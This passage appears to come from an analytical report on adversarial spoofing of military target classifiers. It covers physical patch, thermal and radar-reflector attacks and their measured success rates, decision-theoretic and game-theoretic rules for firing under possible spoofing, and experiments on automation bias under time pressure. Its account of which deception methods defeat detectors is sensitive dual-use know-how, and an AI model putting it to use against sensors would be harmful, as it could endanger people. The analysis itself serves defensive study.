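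For the SAR case, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots on radar. Adding a one-foot reflector to the middle of each vehicle lowered the detector's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and identifies objects, from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought its score back up to 56 per cent. This shows how quickly a defender can adapt to a trick it has already seen, but is little guide to how a detector will perform when an enemy first uses one. Zhang and colleagues add that bright spots attract attention, and that an enemy able to transmit false echoes could deceive human analysts too, so it would have no reason to target only the software.

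In the communications case, simple methods worked better than the sophisticated one. A speaker-identification system recognised Mandarin speakers 82 per cent of the time. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds a computed disturbance that people cannot hear, lowered this to 70 per cent. Plain static lowered it to 56 per cent, and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate, which listeners also didn't notice, lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was designed for use against transcription software. When the researchers sent clips by radio, noise made transcription fail on altered and unaltered clips alike.

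RAND concluded that attacks of this kind, meant to hide objects, pose less risk to American forces than academic papers imply. It recommended combining different sensors, since a printed patch over a vehicle would not fool a radar. It also warned against a simple majority vote among the sensors, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

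### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer results are better for the attacker than RAND's, though most come from short distances, models or simulations. The main ones on vehicles, people and radar targets are these:

| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patches on real cars | About 40 m from a building, 60 m from a drone; full access | Detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75% of normal with a roof patch |
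| Printed decals on toy vehicles | Scaled to match 19–63 m overhead | 0 successes in 21 pairs of photographs |
| Cold patches worn by people | Thermal camera at 4.8–8.4 m | 93% success |
| Four radar reflectors | Simulation; full access | 69% success |

The first row comes from Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), which tested a car roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. Strips laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence most in tests on a computer, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee report the ratio of average confidence with the patch to average confidence without it, so their figures are not success rates. If a detector normally gives a car 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, it misses the car at a ratio of 0.25 but still detects it at 0.75. The roof patch's ratios were between 0.20 and 0.34 in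 the street, but between 0.21 and 0.75 in the car park, which the drone filmed from higher up.

These cars became much harder for software to detect at altitudes where RAND's Jeep had not. The detectors, cameras and patches all differed, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Part of any such effect may also come from covering the car with anything. In Woo and Lee's digital test, mean average precision was 56 per cent without a patch, 20 per cent with a random patch on the roof and 6 per cent with the computed one. The random patch therefore caused more than two-thirds of the drop that the computed one did.

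Shrestha and colleagues found the same in simulation. Between half and nine-tenths of their patch's apparent success against detectors also occurred with a control object of the same size. Their test with toy vehicles, the second row in the table, had no successes in 21 attempts. That is too few attempts to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate predicted by the simulation, because the true rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. They point out that Du and others had earlier made patches on and near real cars work against an overhead detector. Toys are common in this research. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi for its real-world tests.

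The highest success rates come from attacks on thermal cameras at close range. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), cold patches hid people from a detector in every trial between 4.8 and 6 metres, and in more than 85 per cent of trials at 8.4 metres. The effect weakened with distance because the person occupied fewer pixels. A sentry's camera might work at such distances, but most military surveillance does not. *AdvDyn* (2026) achieved 81 per cent success on infrared test images, and found that the patch's strength depended most on its size and contrast. This again suggests that much of the effect comes from simply hiding heat.

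Attacks on radar remain the least tested. The figure in the last row is from *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulated reflectors that keep working as the radar's viewing angle changes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) says that earlier attacks on SAR detectors neglected physical constraints, and proposes one that resembles electronic jamming. It claims strong potential for physical use, but that falls well short of a test against a working radar. SAR images of parked vehicles are also a different kind of input from the tracks of a ship's air-defence radar, so neither result shows how well anyone could disguise a drone approaching a carrier.

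RAND's advice rests partly on the outdated assumption that an adversarial attack is limited to a single type of sensor. *CDUPatch* (2025) presents a printed car patch whose colours also produce a chosen pattern of heat, and reports that it deceived detectors combining visible and infrared images in several real settings. The patch worked reliably only when the camera was within about 50 degrees of head-on. Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one therefore protects a defender less than adding a radar.

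### Whether simple deception is enough

Analysts who agree that computed patterns are fragile draw different lessons from this. Some conclude that the danger is exaggerated. RAND leans towards this view, as does *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which says that the attacks in academic papers may fail in real situations, and that someone with access to the computers will often find ordinary hacking a more practical way to attack the AI system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

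An enemy can also deceive a classifier without mathematics. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack scenario is contrived if an easier method would work as well, and give the example of a stop sign that a vandal could hide from a self-driving car with a plastic sheet. This is a good objection to much of the research, but defenders still have to deal with the easier methods, since a tarpaulin, a dummy or a burst of static can also produce a wrong label. RAND's figures for static and for the reduced sampling rate show that software failed under manipulation that required no knowledge of the model.

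The advantage of a computed pattern over cruder deception is that it can fool the machine while looking harmless to people. This is valuable when an analyst will examine the picture afterwards, but much less so when nobody has time to look. Researchers usually limit the size of the change, ε, so that people will not notice it. An enemy facing a crew with fifteen seconds to decide can ignore that limit and make any change the sensor will pick up. Crude deception therefore becomes more attractive as the time to decide gets shorter.

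RAND's reassurance also covers a narrower problem than firing on an incoming track. RAND considered a vehicle that several sensors watched for a long time, with people confirming each detection. It looked only at missed objects, but a ship's crew also has to worry about false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that a defender who discovers an attack can retrain the model against it, so each attack may work only once. But one successful attack may be enough against a ship. They also estimate that training staff and changing tactics takes weeks, even if new software takes hours. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who know about special defences against patches can often get past them.

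Simple deception in war is well documented. Zhang and colleagues compare the present contest with the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept countering each other's radars. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden Ukrainian decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the decoys and relayed their positions. The newspaper did not attribute the mistakes to a classifier.

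In 2023 Russia laid car tyres on the wings of some parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft from above if there are tyres on its wings. She gave no failure rate, and observers have also explained the tyres as protection against drones. If the tyres did confuse software, Russia did not need to calculate a gradient to achieve this.

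There seems to be no comparable public record of a computed adversarial pattern being used in combat, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. An attacker would keep a working pattern secret so that the other side did not retrain its models, and a defender whose classifier missed a vehicle might never learn it was there.

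## When is it reasonable to act on a classifier that an enemy may be deceiving?

A crew that knows an enemy could spoof its classifier still has to fire or hold fire. A simple rule from decision theory weighs the probability that the object is hostile against the harm each mistake would do. That probability is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the enemy is spoofing, which the enemy can change at any time.

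### The decision rule

Let P be the probability that the object is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let C₁ be the cost of firing on a harmless object and C₂ the cost of failing to fire on an attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − P)C₁, and holding fire has an expected cost of P × C₂. Firing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which means when

P > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

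If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew should fire when P is above 0.5. If firing wrongly is 19 times as bad, P has to exceed 0.95. A captain might use that ratio when the track is either a jet with two aviators aboard or a small drone that another ship would probably stop. For a missile heading towards a carrier, wrongly holding fire may be much worse, and the crew should then fire at a probability well below 0.5. This simplified rule assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that every shot hits.

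To find P, the crew can use Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds that an object is hostile are the probability that it is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless. The prior odds apply before the crew sees the classifier's label, and the posterior odds apply afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the label if the object is hostile divided by the probability of the same label if the object is harmless.

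In an illustrative example, half of the unknown tracks are hostile, so the prior odds are 1. The classifier labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks "hostile" (its detection rate) and 2 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, and P, the probability that a track labelled "hostile" is hostile, is 47.5/48.5, or 0.979. If C₁ is 19 times C₂, the crew should fire.

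As with Patriot's missile warnings, the result depends heavily on how common real threats are. If only one unknown track in ten is hostile, the same label gives P = 0.84, and the crew should hold fire. A crew therefore can't read a classifier's score of 0.93 as a 93 per cent chance that the object is hostile, because the score partly reflects the mix of tracks in the training data, which may be nothing like the traffic that day.

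### How spoofing changes the answer

Now suppose the enemy manipulates 10 per cent of the harmless tracks so that they look hostile, perhaps by transmitting false echoes around returning jets. The manipulation succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the classifier reads the failed attempts correctly. The false-alarm rate becomes

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098.

The likelihood ratio drops from 47.5 to 9.7, and P drops to 0.906. Because P is now below 0.95, the crew should hold fire, even though the same label justified firing before.

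Improving the classifier's accuracy on unmanipulated tracks would not raise P enough to justify firing. If engineers removed every false alarm on those tracks, the manipulated ones would still produce a false-alarm rate of 0.08, and P would be about 0.92. Even if the classifier also detected every hostile track, P would reach only 0.926. To raise P above 0.95 again, the defender has to make manipulation rarer or less successful. In this example, the enemy must either manipulate fewer than 3.8 per cent of harmless tracks or succeed in less than 32 per cent of its attempts.

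The enemy can also disguise its attackers. Without any disguise, the classifier misses 5 per cent of hostile tracks, and an object labelled "not hostile" has a 0.049 chance of being hostile. If the enemy disguises 20 per cent of its attackers and 80 per cent of the disguises work, the classifier misses 20 per cent of hostile tracks, and the chance rises to 0.169. This matters most when missing an attacker is the worse mistake. If it is nine times as bad as firing on a harmless object (C₂ = 9C₁), the crew should fire whenever P, the chance that the object is hostile, exceeds 0.1. The "not hostile" label is then no longer a sufficient reason to hold fire, although the object is still probably harmless. In practice, the crew would look urgently for other evidence.

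Both kinds of spoofing make the label less informative, which moves P back towards the prior of 0.5. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) uses the term *adversary unaware* for a classifier that treats the input it observes as unaltered. A crew makes the same mistake if it keeps using 0.979 after the enemy starts spoofing.

### Why the crew cannot read the attack rate from history

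The calculation needs a figure for how often the enemy manipulates tracks, such as the 10 per cent above. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) list what a defender must know to classify an input that someone may have altered. The defender can learn from clean training data how common each class is and what its members normally look like. The defender must also know what each possible attack does to an input, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how likely the enemy is to choose a particular attack. The paper says this last item "demands strategic thinking".

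A small game shows why. Suppose 1,000 unknown tracks appear in a month, half of them hostile, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. The crew can fire on every track labeled "hostile", or ignore the labels and hold fire. The enemy can leave the harmless tracks alone or manipulate 50 of them. The crew loses 1 point for each attacker it misses and 19 for each harmless track it fires on. The enemy gains 5 points for each harmless track the crew fires on and loses 1 for each track it manipulates. The game leaves out the enemy's gains from its real attackers, because manipulating harmless tracks does not affect those gains.

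| | Enemy leaves harmless tracks alone | Enemy manipulates 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew fires on "hostile" labels | Crew loses 215; enemy gains 50 | Crew loses 956; enemy gains 195 |
| Crew holds fire | Crew loses 500; enemy gains 0 | Crew loses 500; enemy loses 50 |

If the crew fires on every "hostile" label, the enemy does better by manipulating tracks. Once the enemy does so, the crew does better by holding fire. Manipulation is then wasted effort, so the enemy stops, the labels become reliable again, and the crew should go back to firing. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In the only stable outcome, both sides vary their choices unpredictably, with the crew firing on about 26 per cent of "hostile" labels and the enemy manipulating tracks in about 38 per cent of months. The enemy then manipulates an average of 3.8 per cent of harmless tracks, the rate at which P equals 0.95 and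 the crew does equally well by firing or holding fire.

The crew's expected loss in this outcome is 500, the same as if it had no classifier. But if the enemy's attempts at manipulation succeeded less than 22 per cent of the time, they would not be worth the resources they used, even against a crew that fired on every label. The enemy would then give up, and the crew would get the full benefit of the classifier. Increasing the resources needed for each attempt would have the same effect.

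A deceiver also has reason to be unpredictable in published models with other assumptions. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses a game in which a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver, and a detector sometimes raises an alarm if the message is false. The game has no equilibrium in which the messages fully reveal the truth, and under some conditions the players have to randomise. In some numerical examples the deceiver benefits when the detector is highly accurate, so a defender can't assume that a better detector always hurts the enemy.

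A lack of recorded deceptions may also reflect the enemy's restraint. An attacker may stay hidden from a sophisticated defender and act more aggressively against a primitive one, according to *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019), which deals with intrusions into computer-controlled systems. An enemy that can spoof a ship's classifier might similarly save that ability for an important attack.

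Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, modelled an attacker who times attacks according to how much the user relies on the machine. In their model, a visible error makes the user stop relying on it and decide alone. They assumed that the machine normally errs 20 per cent of the time and the person 10 per cent. If the attacker can strike once in ten tasks and the attack always works, attacking on the first task produces an average error rate of 19 per cent, because the more accurate person handles the other nine. Waiting until the last task produces 28 per cent. Their simulations also showed that more attacks were not always more effective. The study had no human subjects. The model also assumes that the attack never fools the person, which is doubtful for a crew that sees the object only through its sensors. But it gives a reason to be wary of a long run of correct labels, because the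 enemy may be waiting for the crew to rely on the classifier before attacking.

The crew's planners can try to predict the rate instead of estimating it from past cases. Naveiro and colleagues propose simulating many possible enemies with different aims and beliefs, working out the best attack for each, and counting how often each attack appears. In the game above, suppose the planners think a wrongful shot could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the enemy, with all values equally likely. If the crew fires on every "hostile" label, 87 per cent of these possible enemies would manipulate tracks, and the expected share of manipulated tracks is 8.7 per cent. If the crew fires on only a quarter of the labels, 49 per cent would manipulate tracks, and the expected share is 4.9 per cent. The planners' estimate therefore depends on how often the crew intends to fire on a "hostile" label.

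This method avoids the assumption, common in game theory, that each side knows the other's aims, which Naveiro and colleagues consider unrealistic in security. The defender instead makes guesses about the enemy, including what the enemy believes the defender will do. They suggest continuing this chain only as far as the defender has information. Their version covers only an enemy who alters malicious inputs, so it fits a disguised drone but would need extending to cover a jet made to look hostile. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, also drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's objective. They show that threshold rules with few parameters describe all the equilibria of their game, which makes the defender's problem easier to compute, though the defender still has to supply beliefs about the attacker.

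These beliefs will often be too vague for a precise answer. If the share of manipulated tracks could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent, P could be anywhere from 0.979 to 0.906, and following the rule means firing at one end of that range and holding fire at the other. The planners may find it easier to judge whether the share is likely to exceed the break-even rate, 3.8 per cent here, than to estimate the share itself.

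### A second sensor and the cost of waiting

Suppose a second sensor labels 90 per cent of hostile objects "hostile" and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 18. If both sensors label an object "hostile", the crew may be tempted to multiply the two likelihood ratios. If the enemy manipulates 10 per cent of harmless tracks, the product is 9.7 × 18, or about 174, and P rises from 0.906 to 0.994, so the crew should fire.

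Multiplying is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent once the true nature of the object is fixed. In other words, among harmless objects, the second sensor must be no more likely to err when the first has erred. If the false echoes that fool the first sensor always fool the second as well, the probability that both label a harmless object "hostile" is

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.081.

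The joint likelihood ratio is then only 10.6, and P is 0.914. The second sensor adds almost nothing, and the crew should still hold fire. Firing is right only if a deception that fools the first sensor fools the second less than about 55 per cent of the time.

Two radars of the same type are a poor check on each other, as the Patriot batteries were in 2003. An encrypted IFF reply is better evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can't fake it without the code. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, since IFF equipment can fail, as the Tornado's did.

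Getting a second reading takes time, and an attacker may become impossible to stop during the delay. Suppose the second sensor is immune to the deception and the crew will fire only if it also indicates "hostile". If the enemy is not spoofing, the crew should wait only if the chance of losing the shot through delay is below about 31 per cent. If the enemy is spoofing 10 per cent of harmless tracks, waiting is worthwhile up to a chance of about 89 per cent. The threshold is higher under spoofing because the first label no longer justifies firing by itself, so a crew that does not wait must hold fire and let through any real attacker.

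Possible deception thus makes waiting more valuable, provided the delay brings evidence the enemy does not control. If the crew waits only for another reading from the deceived sensor, it loses time and learns little. A crew facing a sea-skimming missile will probably lose its chance to fire if it waits at all, but one facing a 340-knot drone usually has time to call the carrier.

### Choosing before the engagement

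No crew can do these calculations in fifteen seconds, so commanders have to make much of the choice beforehand. They do this partly through *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when forces may use their weapons, and partly through the *weapons control status*, a setting they can change for a particular area, time or type of weapon. American forces use three statuses. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire on anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only on objects identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a higher authority.

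Each status implies a different judgement about which of the two mistakes is worse, and gives a spoofer a different task. Under weapons tight, a disguised drone only has to avoid the "hostile" label, so "unknown" is good enough. Under weapons free, it has to pass as friendly, which is harder if that requires an encrypted reply. But weapons free also makes it easier to trick a crew into shooting down a friendly jet, because the enemy may only need to block the jet's reply. Commanders who expect disguised attackers therefore have reason to choose weapons free, while those who expect attempts to provoke friendly fire have reason to choose weapons tight.

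The label also affects who makes the decision. American commanders normally let individual units fire on ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones, but reserve the decision to fire on aircraft for a higher headquarters. This makes sense because missiles leave less time and are less likely to be friendly. But an enemy that can make a jet look like a missile also bypasses the headquarters that might have recognised the jet. The false missile symbol in the Tornado case had a similar effect by accident, since it made the shot a matter of self-defence. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as a right inherent in all rules of engagement, so even under a strict status, a crew may still fire if a false label convinces it that it is under attack.

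Software engineers also make part of the decision. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) compares ways of turning incomplete evidence into probabilities for decisions, and notes that forces normally preprogram their responses to objects identified as friendly, neutral or hostile. When an object is identified as unknown, the operator has to make the high-risk choice. In the paper's example, a display lists every identity whose probability exceeds a preset threshold of 0.0455. Given the same evidence, two of the methods left all four identities on the screen, another left three and another left two. An operator who sees two possibilities may be more confident than one who sees four, though both have the same evidence.

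Commanders must decide the most in advance when they use automatic modes. Under the decision rule, the case for automatic fire is strongest against a fast, low object coming from a direction where no friendly aircraft are flying, because the prior odds that it is hostile are high, a mistaken shot is unlikely to kill anyone friendly, and waiting would probably lose the chance to shoot it down. The case is much weaker against a slow object near the carrier's landing pattern, where commanders could require a second kind of evidence before anyone fires.

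Such rules save time but work only against the kind of enemy their writers expected. An enemy that works out a rule can design its spoofing to satisfy it. In the game, a fixed policy of firing on every "hostile" label gave the enemy a reason to manipulate tracks. Commanders can make spoofing harder by varying when they demand a second source. If the crew in the game could commit itself to firing on slightly fewer than 26 per cent of "hostile" labels, and make the enemy believe it, it would remove that reason and cut its own expected loss from 500 to about 427. No navy would leave a decision to fire to chance, but Vorobeychik and Li, whose 2014 study Naveiro and colleagues cite, proposed randomisation as a defence for classifiers.

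Rules can also go out of date. In December 2025 the American government replaced about ten memoranda on countering drones at home, which it called outdated and inadequate to the current threat, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The new guidance gives commanders on the ground more discretion. They can use evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, such as a call from a pilot who can see the object, but they may have only seconds to decide. One compromise is to write exceptions in advance, such as switching off automatic fire whenever IFF fails, friendly aircraft are landing or another unit reports spoofing. This works only if the crew learns in time that one of these things has happened, and the Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was down.

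## How do people use machine advice when they have only seconds?

Even when commanders have set the rules beforehand, someone in the crew usually sees the classifier's label and can object to it. Researchers have studied how people make this decision by giving them a quick identification task with machine advice that is sometimes wrong. Most of the participants were civilians, 236 were officer cadets and a few dozen were serving operators. The researchers built in the errors and no enemy was deceiving the machine, so the results are evidence about how people respond to ordinary machine errors.

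### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned at once whether each answer was right. Ten test pictures followed, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features partly or wholly hidden.

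After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They read that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained for the task, or that it was still being tested and trained. They could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, though participants did not know this.

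Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate varied with their "AI background", an index of what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people with the least background are wary of the algorithm, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know AI well are more balanced.

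That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data, because the rate includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also had little reason to stand by their own judgement. On the practice pictures, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do no better than chance should take advice from a source that probably does better. Participants with a perfect practice score were more independent, switching after 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice picture wrong.

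Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average. Switching was about 3.5 points higher in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came last, and they were harder because of hidden features as well as less time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the shorter time limit.

### West Point cadets

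In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
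| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures on wrong and correct advice cover only the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

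The table gives two rates for following wrong advice, calculated over different sets of trials. The lower rates, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians, are shares of all the easier trials with advice from the algorithm, including those where the advice was right. The higher rates come from a regression restricted to trials where the advice was wrong. If the advice was wrong in about half of the trials, the cadets made 20 errors in some 258 trials and the civilians 143 in some 796, or 7.8 and 18.0 per cent. The regression's figures differ slightly because it also adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a crew whose classifier is wrong. Because the cadets made so few errors, their true rate when the advice is wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

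The rates for rejecting correct advice need more caution, and they are weak evidence that cadets are averse to algorithms. If the algorithm was right in about half the trials, a rate of 44 or 45 per cent of all trials would mean that participants rejected correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so their count may include participants whose first answer already agreed with the algorithm. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

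Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested, while civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. (Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in the table, so the relative differences are safer to use than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary use. But in this experiment the description carried no information about whether the advice was right, and users of a spoofed classifier are in a similar position. Its labels are wrong but its test record is still good, so an operator who has learned to trust test records may be easier to mislead.

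It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely known, and the cadets three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those three years. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57 per cent were women, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets. The cadets were volunteers from a politics course who earned a small bonus towards their grade. The civilians scored near chance in practice, so some of them may not have been trying very hard. Military training is a plausible explanation, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

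The experiment also left out errors of omission. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so a lack of advice could not lead them to overlook a threat. An enemy who disguises a drone to avoid triggering an alarm relies on people making this error.

### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to a machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make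 mistakes, but they did not know that its responses were random.

In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. Since the robot disagreed half the time, the loss across all trials was about nine percentage points. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. When the machine's advice appeared in a text box, people still changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements.

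The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, but it raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. On a ship, a classifier that repeats an officer's first impression could also raise the officer's confidence, even if the same spoofing misled them both.

When two judges disagree on a two-way question and their errors are independent, the more accurate judge is more likely to be right. A participant who was right 72 per cent of the time should therefore have reversed only if the robot was right more often than that. Many evidently believed it was. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Giving way was reasonable given that belief, but the belief was wrong, and they could not correct it because nobody told them which answers had been right. Crews can have the same problem, since they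 may not learn for hours, if ever, whether a label was correct.

Holbrook and colleagues' 58.3 per cent is a share of disagreements only, so it cannot be compared directly with the West Point figures. If first answers in the aircraft task were as accurate as in practice, the civilians gave way in roughly a third of the cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, and the cadets in roughly a ninth. Both groups could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the drone players had only their memory of a picture seen for less than a second. People seem to resist a machine's advice better when they have something to check it against.

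The study is weaker evidence about time pressure, because participants saw the pictures only briefly but could take as long as they liked to answer. Holbrook and colleagues also say that they did not intend the task to model real military targeting.

Participants gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to attack than to persuade them not to. If so, a human check would work better against spoofing that makes a jet look hostile than against spoofing that makes a drone look friendly. But the participants were in no danger of attack, and a crew that fears for its ship may be easier to persuade to attack than to hold fire.

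### Does less time mean more reliance?

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested the effect of time pressure by varying the viewing time and keeping the task the same. The 129 American volunteers saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether the faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

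The system's advice raised people's accuracy at all three time limits, and helped most when they had seen the faces only briefly. But people with its advice did worse on average than the system would have done alone. When the advice was wrong, it lowered their accuracy at all three limits.

Relying more on a good adviser after a shorter look is sensible. It becomes dangerous when someone has caused the adviser to give a wrong answer, because people rely on it most when they have the least evidence of their own. The experiment provides little evidence of how strong this effect is, because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. The time limit applied only to looking, since participants answered after the faces had disappeared.

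Hua and colleagues note that some experienced staff match faces no better than novices, although highly trained examiners do better. There is little evidence on whether military operators resist bad advice better than volunteers do. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators on an hour-long simulated mission. A target-identification aid reported armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report before the alert disappeared. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent for the others.

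Operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more inclined to believe it over themselves when unsure. Yet two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. In a further analysis, accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. With only 11 people in each group, any of these results could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues recorded how the operators used the aid but report results only for what they said about it, so it is unclear how much the operators relied on it.

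In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel who had trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours while software marked possible targets on sonar images, with some false alarms and some misses. Their detection accuracy held steady, but their trust in the software declined and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A tired officer who is meant to check the machine won't know when to overrule it if they can't tell their good judgements from their bad ones. The participants worked without the software in only one session, when they were still alert, so the study can't show whether the software protected them from the effects of fatigue.

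None of these experiments gave serving operators only a few seconds for the whole decision while someone was deceiving the machine. The experiments with the tightest time limits used civilians and cadets. Two used serving operators, but one ran for an hour and the other for more than a day. The evidence that people rely more on machines under time pressure comes from a task unrelated to weapons.

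### What people see in an altered image

A person who looks at the same picture as the classifier has a large advantage, because changes that completely mislead a model usually leave the object easy for humans to recognize.

Very short viewing times weaken this advantage. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that images altered to fool several models at once also led people to make more errors and to choose the attacker's intended label more often. In one condition, the effect on label choice was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones. According to a summary in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), accuracy fell by about 10 per cent when people saw the images for 60 to 70 milliseconds. The suggested reason is that a glimpse leaves the brain no time to check a first impression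 against what it knows, so it works more like a simple neural network. People in the aircraft task had 7 seconds, about a hundred times longer.

Images altered to fool a model can still influence people slightly when they have time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of nearly identical pictures. Both might show a vase, one altered to make a model see a cat and the other to make it see a truck. When asked which vase looked more like a cat, people chose the first more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer, stress in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that people still saw the original object clearly. An effect this faint is unlikely to make an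 officer mistake a jet for a missile.
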